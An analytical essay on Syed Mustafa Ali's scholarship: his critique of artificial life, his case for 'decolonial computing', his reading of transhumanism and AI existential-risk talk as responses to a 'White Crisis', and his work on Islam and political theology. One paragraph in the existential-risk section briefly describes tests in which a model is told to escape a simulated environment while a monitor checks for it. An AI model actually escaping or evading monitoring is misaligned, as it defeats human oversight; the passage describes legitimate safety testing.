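# Syed Mustafa Ali's decolonial critique of computing, transhumanism and AI

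## From the philosophy of artificial life to decolonial computing

Syed Mustafa Ali is a computing scholar at the Open University, a British distance-learning university. Ali argues that computing continues the hierarchies of European colonialism, and proposes a "decolonial computing" concerned with who does computing, from where and for whom. Since about 2017 Ali has extended the argument to transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology, and to the fear that AI might wipe out humanity, which Ali connects with a "White Crisis" over the loss of white dominance. Ali also writes about religion, Islam and AI. Nearly all of this work is philosophy and social theory, so its merit depends mainly on its arguments.

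Ali trained as an engineer. Ali's university profile lists a degree in electronics and computer science from University College London (1990), a master's in digital electronics from Brunel University (1992) and a doctorate from Brunel's electrical engineering department (1999). The doctoral thesis, whose subject was unusual for that department, used the German philosopher Martin Heidegger's idea of *poiesis* to criticise attempts to make lifelike things emerge from computation. After a year as a lecturer at Brunel, Ali moved to the Open University, chaired its Java programming courses for much of the 2010s, and became a Senior Lecturer in 2026.

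### How a thing comes to be

Artificial life is the attempt to build systems, often in software, that reproduce, compete and evolve as living things do. Its central idea is computational emergence, in which a programmer writes simple rules for many small parts, and the parts interact to produce behaviour that nobody programmed. In *Too Far, Yet Not Far Enough*, Ali (2003) quotes the explanation of Christopher Langton, a founder of the field, that the interesting behaviour in a non-linear system is a property of the interactions between parts and disappears when someone studies the parts one at a time. If life is also a property of interactions, perhaps a computer can host it. Simon Penny describes researchers in the field as divided over whether evolving digital species are alive.

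Ali's thesis criticised this hope, and *The nature of the artificial* (Ali, 2002) restates the main step of that critique. *Poiesis* is Greek for making, or bringing-forth, and Heidegger used it for any coming into being. A plant brings itself forth (*physis*), while a table needs a carpenter (*techne*). Ali holds that what a thing is cannot be separated from how it came to be, so things that come to be in different ways differ in their being. A maker treats materials as objects, removes them from the relations they stood in and joins them according to a plan. The new relations are external, meaning that the parts would be what they are without them. In an organism, by contrast, the relations help to make the parts what they are. Ali concludes that every artefact is an aggregate, however lifelike its behaviour.

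Ali developed this idea using the philosophy of Alfred North Whitehead, whose followers hold that the basic events of nature all have some minimal experience. Some combinations of these events, such as an animal, have a unified experience of their own, while others, such as a stone, do not. A unified individual also partly causes itself, and a technician can prepare the conditions for this self-causation but cannot supply it. Ali's example is artificial insemination, which produces a complete organism only because natural processes take over after the technician has finished.

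In *The end of the Dreyfus affair* (2002), Ali explains why he did not stay with Heidegger. Hubert Dreyfus's reading of Heidegger seemed to offer a way to build systems from which conscious experience would emerge. Ali objects that Heidegger took nature to be without experience, which leaves unsolved the "hard problem" of how consciousness arises from matter that has none.

One reply comes from functionalism, the view that what makes something a mind or an organism is how its parts are organised and what they do, regardless of its origin. Urea from a laboratory, for example, is the same substance as urea from a kidney. Ali could answer that urea is not an individual with an inner life. A harder problem for him is that if all of nature's basic events have some experience, then so do the events in a silicon chip. Whether they form a mind would then depend on how they are organised, which is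 the functionalist's own criterion.

Ali argues that behaviour cannot settle the matter. People completely paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome may be fully conscious, and John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment describes intelligent-looking behaviour without understanding. This seems right, but it also means that no behaviour could show that a computer is a mere aggregate. Ali concludes only that, if Whitehead's picture of nature is correct, copying life in an artefact is probably hopeless, so a reader who doubts Whitehead has little reason to accept the rest of his argument.

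Two ideas from this period matter for the later work. The first is that one can learn what a thing is by asking how it came about. The second comes from the 2003 paper, a reply to the philosopher Héctor José Huyke, who had argued that technologies have ends of their own. Ali argued instead that any aims a large technical system seems to pursue derive from people acting together. Ali now writes that large language models make it necessary to return to some of these early questions.

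### Race as information

*Race: The Difference That Makes a Difference* (Ali, 2012), published in the journal *tripleC*, brought together critical race theory and the philosophy of information, two fields that had had little contact. Its subtitle adapts the cyberneticist Gregory Bateson's definition of information. Bateson gave the example of a piece of chalk, which has endless differences within itself and from its surroundings. Only the few differences that affect something able to respond to them become information. Bateson credited this idea to Immanuel Kant.

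Ali takes his account of race from the philosopher Charles W. Mills. For Mills, race is a political system that sorts human beings into full persons and "subpersons" and assigns rights accordingly. It has no basis in biology but is real, much as money is. Mills also argued that Kant's ranking of the races limits who is included in his account of the dignity of persons. Ali uses this common link to justify reading each concept through the other.

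*Decolonising Computing?*, a talk Ali gave for Black History Month in 2020, includes an example that illustrates both readings. A BBC investigation found that the British government's online passport photo checker rejected photographs of women with darker skin more than twice as often as those of lighter-skinned men. Reading race as information means seeing that skin shade, one of countless differences between two portraits, becomes information in Bateson's sense when it changes what happens next, so that one applicant can continue while the other has to take another picture. Reading information through race means asking who decided what a legible face looks like, and whose faces they were looking at when they set the threshold.

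Calling race "information" adds little by itself, since any category with consequences would also count as information. The question about the threshold is more useful because an engineer can check the answer.

Ali uses *whiteness* to mean a position of power, defined by its relation to other racial groups and treated as the unmarked standard. Skin colour is only part of this. In the 2020 talk, Ali pictures a pyramid with white Europeans at the top, Black and African people at the base, and other groups competing for position in between. Elsewhere, Ali says that people who are neither white nor Western can also hold West-centred views.

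### The argument for decolonial computing

Ali proposed decolonial computing in a 2014 conference paper and restated it two years later for a student magazine, in Ali (2016), in *A Brief Introduction to Decolonial Computing*. The core of it is short:

1. The modern world took shape through European expansion from 1492 onwards, and there is no modernity without colonialism.
2. Formal colonial rule largely ended in the 1960s, but colonial ways of ranking people and knowledge survived it.
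3. Computing is a modern phenomenon.
4. So computing is colonial.

The opening premise relies on the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein, who described a single capitalist *world system* with a European core and a non-European periphery. Decolonial writers call it the modern/colonial world system. Ali cites the literary scholar Ania Loomba's figure that by the 1930s European colonies and former colonies covered 84.6 per cent of the world's land. In the 2020 talk, Ali acknowledges that Romans, Arabs and Ottomans had also colonised, but says they did so only regionally and without a worldwide hierarchy of races.

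*Coloniality*, a term from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, refers to the social rankings and rankings of knowledge that outlived formal colonial rule. A university that files European thought under "philosophy" and Indian thought under "area studies" would be a simple example. Ramón Grosfoguel, another decolonial writer, treats race as the principle that ties together many hierarchies, including economic and sexual ones, without reducing them to race.

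Decolonial writers ask who is doing the knowing (the "body-politics" of knowledge) and from where (its "geo-politics"). They suspect that a view presented as universal is usually that of a particular person, most often a white Western man.

Ali starts from Paul Dourish and Scott Mainwaring, who in 2012 found a "colonial impulse" in ubiquitous computing, meaning computing built into everyday objects such as swipe cards and sensors. Ali thinks their critique doesn't go far enough and that computing itself is "colonial through and through". He also draws on Heidegger, who saw cybernetics as a way of treating everything, including people, as stock to be processed and moved around. Ali extends this idea to big data.

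Dourish and Mainwaring belonged to an existing school, *postcolonial computing*, which studies culture and power in the design of technology. Ali argues that the school inherits postcolonial theory's neglect of economics, and that its dependence on French thinkers such as Foucault and Derrida makes it a Eurocentric critique of Eurocentrism. He risks the same charge himself, since he relies on Heidegger. His more specific complaint is that the school's writers say nothing about race or reparations. Dourish and Mainwaring speak of responsibility for "what we built yesterday", and Ali asks who "we" are. The question seems fair, since the people who built the systems were often not the people harmed by them.

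Ali's other main source is Dilan Mahendran's 2011 doctoral dissertation at Berkeley. Mahendran argued that race and computation grew out of the same split between mind and body. European thought identified the human being with detached, calculating reason. Alan Turing's digital computer took this to its limit by removing the body, while racial thinking reduced non-Europeans to mere bodies. Mahendran describes computation as an "angelic ascent" from the body and race as a "hellish descent" into it.

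Ali found this incomplete, because computing researchers had since rediscovered the body. Designers of wearable and gesture-controlled devices, Dourish among them, often talk about embodied users. Ali argues that they mean an abstract body, which mostly white, male, Western designers have stripped of race and presented as everyone's. The 2016 essay gives no example of a device failing in this way, but the 2020 talk describes an automatic soap dispenser that responded only to white hands and not to Black ones.

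Ali resists the view that this is a result of poor testing that better data would fix, drawing on a 2018 essay about the "seductive diversion" of solving bias in AI. Adding more Black faces to a training set makes a recognition system more accurate, but if the police mainly use the system in Black neighbourhoods, greater accuracy may leave the people there worse off. This argument is strong for surveillance but does not carry over to soap dispensers, where accuracy is all anyone wants.

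Ali concludes that anyone who designs, builds or studies computing has two duties. The first is to consider who they are and where they stand in the world system. The second is to try to design with and for people at its periphery, using those people's own ways of knowing, to weaken the imbalance of power. These duties include no guidance on what a designer should do when people at the periphery disagree with one another.

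### Does "modern" imply "colonial"?

Taken at face value, the four steps prove too much. If being modern were enough to make something colonial, then vaccines, trade unions, the independence movements of the 1960s and decolonial theory would all be colonial, and calling computing colonial would not distinguish it from anything else modern.

In a footnote to the book chapter *Prolegomenon to the Decolonization of Internet Governance*, Ali (2018) withdraws the general claim because it would make decolonial theory itself a colonial discourse. Ali keeps the narrower claim that computing is colonial. Yet in the sentence that carries the footnote, Ali still calls internet governance "necessarily colonial" insofar as it is modern. Without the general claim, the fact that computing is modern doesn't show that it is colonial, so the argument has to rest on something specific to computing.

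In his 2020 talk, Ali notes that Charles Babbage designed calculating engines in imperial Britain, that Turing broke codes in the Second World War, and that ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, came out of the Cold War. He disclaims any definitive answer here, and he is right to, because "against the backdrop of" empire or war is a weak connection. Many things happened against that backdrop, and Turing's codebreaking helped defeat Nazi Germany, which was conquering an empire of its own. A convincing history would trace particular methods, institutions or money from colonial rule into computing.

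Ali's later talk *Decolonising Computing (?)* has better material. It points to the present-day extraction of rare earth minerals, land, water and outsourced labour, and to standards and algorithms that may favour those already in charge. Researchers can examine such claims one supply chain or standard at a time, without a theory of modernity. Ali also allows that the tie between computing and colonialism may be a historical accident, in which case people could in principle undo it. That is a weaker claim than "colonial through and through", and it fits poorly with the doctoral thesis's principle that a thing's origin determines what it is.

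Ali has been fairly open about the weak points of decolonial computing. In the 2016 essay, Ali calls it "somewhat under-theorised". In the 2020 talk, Ali expressed "a certain ambivalence, possibly agnosticism" about whether computing can be decolonised at all, and said that the case for decolonising must be made anew for each thing people propose to decolonise. In *Decolonising computing?* (2021), Ali goes further and asks whether computing deserves a central place in society even in a decolonial form. By the later talk, Ali was speaking of "increasing pessimism" and recommending reparations, a redistribution of wealth and infrastructure, and a qualified "de-computerisation".

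This last proposal is in tension with the duty to build systems with and for the periphery, where some people want more computing than they have. Redistribution might reconcile the two, with less computing in rich countries and more elsewhere, but Ali only outlines this idea.

### In the classroom and on the internet

The most practical result so far is a curriculum project that Ali led in the Open University's computing school. According to the Open University's *Decolonising Computing (eSTEeM)*, the project aimed to rethink what the school teaches and how, and used Ali's two duties as its theoretical basis.

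Three of Ali's colleagues asked the students for their views and reported them in *Perspectives of Distance Learning Students on How to Transform Their Computing Curriculum* (2024). In June 2022 the university invited 3,695 undergraduates on 17 modules to take a survey. Of these, 399 completed it and 394 let the team use their data. The respondents were 86.3 per cent white and 78.7 per cent male, close to the school's student body. They rated twelve statements on a five-point scale and could answer five open questions. Nine of the statements came from an existing questionnaire on culturally sensitive curricula. Nine students then joined online workshops.

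The team sorted the open answers about decolonisation into positive, neutral and negative, and found them broadly positive, though less so on later questions. One student wanted a view broader than the European one. Another had "no idea, too many fancy words going on". A third called decolonisation part of an "insane woke ideology". Some supporters also had worries, for instance that the university would leave the work of educating everybody else to its few minority students.

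About one in ten people replied, and those with strong feelings were probably more likely to answer, so the results are a poor guide to how common each opinion is. The team asked about an idea rather than testing a changed course, and had no specific programme to propose.

The article takes its subtitle from the objection that "there isn't anything there to be decolonised". This is hard to answer for a lesson on loops in Java. Ali replies that the technical core is only one part of computing, which also includes devices, standards, regulation and the people who do the work. The survey team mention something more concrete, the links between early statistics and eugenicists such as Francis Galton. A lecturer could teach these links in an afternoon and let students judge how much they still matter.

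Ali has written at greatest length about internet governance, the setting of the technical standards and public rules by which the internet runs, in the 2018 chapter of some 75 pages. Much of it examines the work of two prominent scholars, Laura DeNardis and Milton Mueller, for colonial assumptions, which Ali accepts may be unintended. Ali criticises the "multi-stakeholder" model, in which companies, engineers, campaigners and governments all take part, suspecting that it masks a Northern system that merely invites the South to join. Ali wants governance "of, by and for" the Global South instead. Ali also revisits the campaign for a New World Information and Communication Order and the later World Summit on the Information Society, and argues that shifts of power over this period delayed decolonisation.

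Ali says the chapter barely touches the usual questions of who controls critical resources and who sets the protocols, so it is mostly a study of how people write about internet governance. A 2018 conference paper on "datafication" is also mostly about how people write on its subject. In it, Ali objected to critics of big data who use colonisation as a metaphor, worrying that they put the troubles of Western internet users back at the centre by invoking a violence that other people suffered. In the 2020 talk, though, Ali welcomed the phrase "data colonialism" as a sign that the wider argument was catching on.

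Ali's newest piece on the subject is "Internet Decolonized? A Methodologically Dystopian Perspective", a chapter in *Internet Decolonized*, edited by Butt and Franklin (2026). A bookseller lists the book for publication on 16 December 2026. The preceding chapter, by Caroline Wesson and J.P. Singh, discusses authoritarian populism within the Global South as a difficulty for any internet run "by and for" the South.

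## Transhumanism and existential risk as responses to a crisis of whiteness

Decolonial computing mostly concerns existing machines, but around 2017 Ali turned to the machines and people that some technologists hope to create. Transhumanists want to use genetics, robotics, information technology and nanotechnology to extend human abilities, perhaps so far that the result would no longer clearly be human. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such future beings "posthuman" and uses "transhuman" for the stage in between. The most ambitious proposal is mind uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to a computer. Olle Häggström describes its attractions in *Transhumanism*, a collection edited by Hofkirchner and Kreowski. An uploaded person, he writes, could travel as easily as a file and keep backup copies in case of a fatal accident.

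Ali thinks this project is partly a response to the loss of white dominance. He first made this argument in a short conference paper, *Transhumanism and/as Whiteness* (2017), and applied it to fears about AI in *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"* (2019). He then expanded the conference paper into a chapter of the same name for Hofkirchner and Kreowski's collection (2020).

The "and/as" in these titles comes from the media scholar Wendy Hui Kyong Chun's *Introduction: Race and/as Technology* (2009), where she proposed asking what people do with race rather than what it is. American segregationists, for example, used visible features to sort people, whatever biologists thought about race. Chun calls "race as technology" a simile, meaning that the two are comparable but not identical. Ali borrows this method, using "and" to draw attention to how transhumanism and whiteness affect each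 other, and "as" to suggest treating transhumanism as one of the forms whiteness takes.

In 2020, Ali concluded that transhumanism should be understood as whiteness when viewed through the theory of "algorithmic racism". This conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether the theory is sound.

### White Crisis

Ali uses "White Crisis" for a period in which non-white people increasingly contest white dominance and those who benefit from it feel threatened. The idea comes from the geographer Alastair Bonnett, who studied British writing on race from 1890 to 1930. Bonnett found that authors proclaimed white supremacy most boldly in the same years that they warned the white race was in trouble, and called one "the flip-side of the other". This makes sense, since people who think they are entitled to rule will see any challenge as a disaster. Later authors wrote less about the white race and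 more about "the West", which they also declared doomed. Ali's examples run from Lothrop Stoddard's *The Rising Tide of Color* (1920) to Douglas Murray's *The Strange Death of Europe* (2017).

Ali believes the crisis returned in the 2010s, and counts Donald Trump's election, Brexit and the rise of the far right as one response to it. He prefers the sociologist Gurminder Bhambra's account of the two votes to the view of many commentators that they were a revolt of the poor. Bhambra argued that middle-class white voters decided both results and that growing equality bothered them more than hardship did. Ali sees transhumanism as a second, quieter response to the crisis.

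Ali acknowledges in a note that Bonnett's account is more complicated, because in it the white "masses" also figured as a threat to white supremacy. This matters because a wish to rise above the masses could make transhumanism attractive for reasons of class alone.

Put together, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Since 1492 a world system has ranked people by race, with Europeans as fully human and everyone else as less.
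2. The people at the top have changed the names and justifications for this ranking several times while keeping the ranking itself.
3. A challenge from below gives them a reason to change the terms again, and such a challenge is now under way.
4. Non-white thinkers and movements are contesting the European idea of "the human", so being human is losing its value as a mark of rank.
5. Transhumanists propose a rank above the human. They draw on European humanism, and most of them are white, male and Western.
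6. So transhumanism is partly a way to keep the old ranking in new terms.

In a note to the chapter for Hofkirchner and Kreowski, Ali says that White Crisis contributes to transhumanism but is not its only cause, since people have looked to technology for salvation for centuries. Ali says the crisis adds "a sense of urgency".

The timing is inconclusive. Hofkirchner and Kreowski trace transhumanism to the 1920s and 1930s, which overlaps with Bonnett's period, but they say it gained most of its momentum over the past three decades, a period that began well before Trump and Brexit. Its recent growth also has a simpler explanation. Farman (2022) notes in the encyclopedia entry *Transhumanism* that many technology companies and start-ups have taken up transhumanist concerns, and these companies have had a great deal of money to spend. Ali can accept this as one of the other causes, but he would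 then need a way to estimate how much White Crisis contributes, and he doesn't offer one.

### Algorithmic racism

Ali suggests that racism has worked like a loop in a computer program since at least the sixteenth century, with each pass starting from the result of the last. He calls this "algorithmic racism", a phrase that usually refers to biased software.

The people at the top of the hierarchy first called themselves Christian, then European, then white, and more recently Western. Their justifications also changed, from religious to philosophical to scientific to cultural, though the older ones remained beneath the newer ones. A ranking might need such updates because, once a "heathen" is baptised, religion no longer separates the colonised from the colonist, but skin colour still does. Chun describes how, after the Second World War, many scientists publicly renounced overtly racist science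 and racist arguments moved from nature to culture.

Throughout these changes the "line of the human" separated Europeans, who counted as human, from non-Europeans, who counted as subhuman. Ali argues that the line is now moving up, so that as non-white people win recognition as human, white people become transhuman and the distance between the two groups stays the same. He quotes Monirul Islam's remark that "today's subaltern", or person in a subordinate position, "is tomorrow's human or pre-posthuman".

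Ali makes a related point against the philosopher Janina Sombetzki, who noticed that technological posthumanists want a "new race" yet keep saying that "we" will be uploaded. Ali replies that "we" was already a problem, because Europeans had divided humanity into "us" and "them" long before anyone proposed to surpass humanity.

The history up to "Western" is plausible, and other scholars support much of it. The last step is a forecast, since nobody is transhuman yet. The line between enhanced and unenhanced people might follow money, which would put a rich family in Mumbai above a poor white family in Ohio. Ali could answer that wealth still largely follows colonial lines. In *Muslim, Not Supermuslim*, a critique of Roy Jackson's case for an Islamic transhumanism, Ali (2024) also points out that the "wide access" to technology Bostrom promises need not be equal access. That seems right, and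 researchers could check it by counting who gets enhancements as they come on the market.

The algorithm metaphor causes more trouble. A programmer can write down the rule an algorithm follows. Ali calls algorithmic racism a "meta-process" linking different periods, but gives no rule for predicting its next version or for recognising when a new idea about human beings is not another version of racism. Without one, almost any theory of human improvement that started in Europe could be made to fit.

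### Why critical posthumanism is no protection

Some academics who call themselves posthumanists, known as "critical" posthumanists, object to treating "Man", in practice a white European man, as the measure of everything. They also question the boundaries between humans, animals and machines, but have no interest in mind uploading. Their views seem compatible with Ali's.

Ali thinks technologists can absorb the ideas of critical posthumanists. He starts from a warning by Neil Badmington, himself a critic of humanism, about posthumanists who claim to reject "Man" while extending his dominance. Ali finds the weakness in the concept of information. Suppose a critical posthumanist argues that people, animals and machines are all patterns of information, in order to show that humans have no special privilege. A technologist can agree and add that a pattern can move to better hardware, so the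 theory meant to displace "Man" helps to justify enhancing him. Ali includes Donna Haraway's "Cyborg Manifesto" among the works that rely on informational concepts, and worries that the whole debate postpones decolonisation.

This could happen, but Ali names no transhumanist who arrived at their position this way. Some critical posthumanists have also guarded against it. N. Katherine Hayles, whom Ali cites, is well known for attacking the idea that information can exist without a body.

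In 2017, *Transhumanism and/as Whiteness* presented transhumanism as partly a reaction to critical posthumanists. By 2020 Ali had revised this argument too, replacing the posthumanists with non-white challengers in general. This is an improvement, because probably few engineers in California felt threatened by critical posthumanist theory.

### How white is transhumanism?

Ali's main evidence for the fifth premise is a survey in which 85.4 per cent of transhumanists called themselves white, 3.3 per cent Asian, 1.0 per cent black and 10.0 per cent members of multiple races. Ali cites a 2013 article, but the survey took place in 2012. Pellissier (2012), in *Transhumanists*, reports that 818 people answered the survey's 49 questions between 10 and 18 July, and that the transhumanist organisation Terasem paid for it.

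The poll ran on SurveyMonkey, according to the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), where Pellissier was managing director. Prominent transhumanists announced it to thousands of followers on social media, and the editor of a transhumanist magazine made it a feature article. Another editor refused to link to it over concerns about privacy and method. So the respondents selected themselves, and many probably came from the same few people's online circles. They were 90.1 per cent male. Pellissier's summary gives the type of place they lived in (43.8 per cent chose "large city") but not the country, which makes it hard to say how unusual the racial figures are.

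Of the computing students who answered the Open University's curriculum survey, 86.3 per cent were white, but few people would conclude that they were studying computing to protect white dominance. In another survey, IEET found that "technoprogressives", who are mostly left-leaning transhumanists, were 91 per cent white or European and 91 per cent male, and remarked that surveys of transhumanist and left-wing movements usually find a similar profile. If left-wing movements have the same profile, we can't use it to tell which movements defend a racial hierarchy.

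Ali's other figure comes from Singularity University, a Californian organisation that teaches business people and others about emerging technology. Ali looked at its website on 24 May 2017 and found that 82 per cent of its faculty speakers were "identifiable as white". Ali does not give the number of speakers or the method used to identify them as white.

I would not put much weight on the exact percentages, but together they make it very likely that white men dominated organised, English-speaking transhumanism in the 2010s.

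The figures are also a poor match for the thesis, because respondents reported their own ethnicity, whereas Ali normally uses "whiteness" to mean a position of power.

### What the numbers can't show

Even perfect figures would show only who transhumanists are, not what transhumanism is for. Chess clubs and model railway societies can be very white without serving white supremacy. *The Whiteness of AI*, a study of why people picture intelligent machines as white, keeps these questions separate by first considering whether the pictures simply reflect the white surroundings of the people who make them, before turning to stronger readings.

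In *Muslim, Not Supermuslim*, Ali anticipates the objection and replies that thinking of transhumanism as whiteness helps us understand how it functions. But this reply restates the theory that the figures were supposed to support.

A better reply is that transhumanists could preserve a racial hierarchy they dislike. The rhetorician Dale Carrico, whom Ali quotes, observed in 2012 that people can benefit from racist legacies while sincerely opposing racism. For example, a university that favours the children of its graduates may keep its intake white without anyone wanting that result. Pellissier didn't welcome the survey's findings, and in *My Favorite H+ Philosophers* (2012) he complained about the movement's narrow appeal and asked, "Where's everyone else?" But we can show the effect of the university's rule by comparing who gets in with and without it, whereas Ali identifies no comparable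 effect of transhumanism, such as money or medical care that went to white people because of it.

Non-white transhumanists pose another problem for the thesis. Ali calls advocates in India "the exception that proves the rule" and suggests that they speak regional dialects of a global white language. If white transhumanists support the thesis and Indian ones don't count against it, it is hard to see who could count against it. Ali could fix this by saying in advance what would. He could say, for example, that the thesis would be false of Indian transhumanists if they set their own aims, controlled their own institutions and mainly benefited people in India. Historians could then investigate the "dialect" claim as they would any other claim about influence.

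Published criticism of these papers seems sparse, even from the people with the most reason to reply. Altmetric, a service that tracks online attention, lists two mentions of Ali's 2020 chapter, though this is a poor measure of its scholarly influence. Ali presented the 2019 paper at CenSAMM's 2018 conference *Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypse*, where the programme lists Robert Geraci, the religion scholar whose work the paper criticises, as a keynote speaker. Geraci then co-edited the journal symposium that published the paper and wrote its introduction with Robinson. Ali also disagrees with James Hughes, a sociologist and prominent transhumanist, insisting that "race war" is real and not an anti-globalist conspiracy theory.

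### The claim about existential risk

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Ali approaches it through what Geraci calls "Apocalyptic AI", a genre of popular science in which researchers promise that intelligent machines will bring paradise and that people will eventually upload their minds. Ali traces the genre's religious background as far back as the Crusades, but his racial argument doesn't depend on that history.

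Ali's argument depends on reading "the world" in "the end of the world" as the racial order that began in 1492. Ali argues that people who benefit from that order may experience its decline as the end of everything. Ali also notes who is presented as the rescuer, citing the March 2017 British edition of *Wired*, an issue on the end of the world. Its article about "Earth's Guardians" who were "Here to Save Us" had a photograph of six white Europeans, and Ali asks who "us" refers to.

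Ali claims, fairly cautiously, that Apocalyptic AI is at the least a "rhetorical strategy" by which white people can hold on to dominance while others contest it. This doesn't imply that the danger is imaginary. Ali adds that the larger threat may be intelligence augmentation, the gradual spread of "smart" technologies that change people without anyone announcing a new species. Ali discusses this idea in only part of a sentence and gives no example, but a wearable monitor that an employer makes staff use might be one.

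Carrico and the philosopher Luciano Floridi regard talk of an AI apocalypse as a distraction from the real problems technology causes. Ali sympathises, but objects that both see the world system as capitalist and neglect race. If he is right, the talk also casts white Westerners as the guardians of humanity. Changing the subject would then not be enough, because it would leave them in that role.

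Ali treats the promise of paradise and the fear of extinction as two sides of the same thing. This is a difficulty for his argument because, although some people hold both, many who fear extinction want to slow AI down, which would be an unlikely way to gain a new rank above humanity. Ali's best answer is that restraint can also protect a hierarchy. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons while other members promise not to build any, and an AI treaty on that model could keep today's leaders in front. This worry is reasonable, but China is one of the five, so such a treaty wouldn't divide countries neatly into white and non-white.

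### Is the danger a political question?

Ali ends the 2019 paper by claiming that whether Apocalyptic AI is possible or plausible should be judged politically, not philosophically, theologically or scientifically. Taken literally, this is a mistake, because a political motive for making a claim doesn't settle whether the claim is true. A landlord may say a building is unsafe just to get the tenants out, but the only way to learn whether it is unsafe is to inspect it.

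Researchers can inspect AI systems much better now than they could in 2019. For example, they can tell a model to break out of a simulated computer environment and record whether a monitoring program detects the attempt. A successful escape would be evidence about whether people can keep control of AI, though it wouldn't show that extinction is likely. A laboratory in Lagos or Beijing could repeat the test, and the result wouldn't depend on how the testers feel about the decline of the West.

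The Chinese government voiced a similar concern in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which called for AI to remain under human control. White Crisis is a poor explanation for this statement, although the statement doesn't prove that AI is dangerous and China's leaders have their own reasons to favor control. Ali could call it another variant of Western discourse, but that would make his thesis even harder to refute.

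Ali's statement is more defensible if "plausible" means believable enough for people to spend money and attention on. Plausibility in this sense is partly political. Two people can agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe and still disagree about who should decide which risks to take, or about what counts as a catastrophe. Conquest and disease destroyed whole societies in the Americas after 1492, but a definition of existential risk that covers only threats to humanity as a whole would exclude their destruction.

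## Religion, Islam and AI

Ali's 2019 paper on existential risk also makes a religious argument, which covers a much longer period than the racial one. It starts from Robert Geraci's observation that Apocalyptic AI promises much the same things as ancient Jewish and Christian prophecies about the end of the world. In the prophecies, God ends the struggle between good and evil and gives the saved new, purified bodies. Apocalyptic AI places knowledge, machines and minds on the good side and ignorance and flesh on the bad side, and its saved move into computers.

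Ali accepts most of this but has two complaints. One is that Geraci mostly ignores race, which Ali found mentioned only twice in the works he consulted. Skin is one of the main features people use to assign each other to races, so Ali thinks that anyone who writes about escaping "the body" should ask whose body it is. That question is reasonable, but people of every colour grow old and die, which is enough to make some of them want a different body.

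Ali's other complaint is about how Geraci treats Islam. Geraci presents the medieval Islamic world as a source of ideas, such as alchemy and the homunculus, an artificial little man. Ali sees it mainly as the rival against which Christian Europe defined itself. He points out that Geraci cites the historian David Noble on technology's role in the war against the Antichrist, the great enemy of the last days, but doesn't say who Christians thought the Antichrist was. Noble reports that the twelfth-century abbot Joachim of Fiore identified the Antichrist as Saladin, the Muslim ruler who took Jerusalem from the crusaders. Other Christians thought it was Muhammad, and Martin Luther thought it was the papacy.

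### From the Crusades to mind uploading

In Ali's account, the Crusades, which began in 1095, gave Western Christians a template for later conquests. Joachim of Fiore, who shared the crusaders' outlook, divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit, with the last still to come. Christopher Columbus held similar views and hoped to free Jerusalem from Muslim rule, and his voyages began the modern/colonial world system. Several writers find echoes of Joachim's ideas in talk about computers. The futurist Kevin Kelly remarked that people who talk about information could be talking about the Holy Spirit, and Ray Kurzweil, a prominent advocate of mind uploading, called one of his books *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

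Ali's argument can sound like the "clash of civilisations", the political scientist Samuel Huntington's theory that the West and Islam are bound to conflict. But Ali rejects the idea of an eternal war, which leaves out long periods of friendly contact. On his account, hostility to Islam began for particular historical reasons and then became a habit of Western institutions, which means people can unlearn it. It intensifies under some conditions, as in nineteenth-century Orientalism and present-day Islamophobia. Ali is vague about these conditions, however, so his account would fit a century of good relations, treated as a lull, as well as a century of bad ones.

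To show that an attitude lasted for nine centuries, a historian needs evidence that people didn't invent similar ones several times. Scholars who compare old manuscripts have the same problem. Correct text shared by two copies is weak evidence of how they are related, but if both have the same strange mistake, one scribe probably copied the other or both copied a third. For ideas, the equivalent would be a reader known to have had a particular book, a school that taught it, or a detail so peculiar that two people would be unlikely to think of it separately.

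Some of the early links are of this kind, since Columbus endorsed Joachim's ideas. *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology* (Ali, 2024) adds the Spanish scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, who published a call for war against the Turks in 1529. About twenty years later, he took part in the Valladolid debate on the humanity of the peoples of the Americas. The historian Tomaž Mastnak finds that both Sepúlveda and his opponent, Bartolomé de las Casas, organised their reasoning around the figure of "the Turk".

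The evidence for the later links is much weaker. Different thinkers could easily have divided history into three independently. Ali also notes that other writers find Joachim's pattern in Hegel, Comte and Marx, and such a widespread influence explains little about any one thinker. Even proof that Joachim's ideas reached Kurzweil wouldn't show that hostility to Islam came with them. Kelly's remark mentions the Holy Spirit but not Saladin. A comparison with Japan would help, and Geraci has already written about robotics there in relation to Buddhism and Shinto. If Japanese engineers with no Christian background have the same hopes of leaving the body, then those hopes don't require a crusading past.

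Ali also thinks that a logic of war partly drives Apocalyptic AI. Geraci mentions Cold War fears, and Ali replies that the Soviet Union was a short-lived enemy compared with Islam. But the length of a rivalry is a poor guide to its influence on a particular technology. The American officers who paid for much of early computing, for example, were worried about Soviet bombers.

### Whiteness in the place of God

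In the 2024 paper, Ali moves from theology to political theology, the study of how ideas about God and ideas about political power shape each other. He draws on two claims by the German jurist Carl Schmitt, a member of the Nazi party. Schmitt wrote in 1922 that the sovereign is whoever can decide on an exception, meaning a suspension of the law. He also held that modern theories of the state reuse religious ideas, with the all-powerful God becoming the all-powerful lawgiver. Ali calls this position above the law the "God-spot" and argues that something other than a state could fill it.

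His example is the attempt to agree on a UN treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which he says powerful states such as the US and China keep blocking. This doesn't fit Schmitt very well, because Schmitt was writing about someone who sets aside a law already in force, and international law lets any state refuse to sign a treaty. A closer example would be a government that suspended its privacy laws in an emergency so that software could track its citizens.

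Ali takes his account of race from the literary scholar Jared Hickman. Hickman argues that religion never went away, whereas many decolonial writers say that Europeans first ranked people by religion and later, as religion declined, by race. He calls race a theological construct because he thinks that after 1492, when peoples with different gods found themselves on a single globe, the old distance between God and his creatures reappeared as a distance between white people and everyone else.

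Ali connects this with the philosopher Lewis Gordon's work on theodicy, the defence of God's goodness despite the evil in the world. One such defence blames God's creatures for the evil. Gordon thinks people defend a racial order in the same way. For example, a school system that fails its Black pupils can still look perfect if everyone agrees that the pupils lack something.

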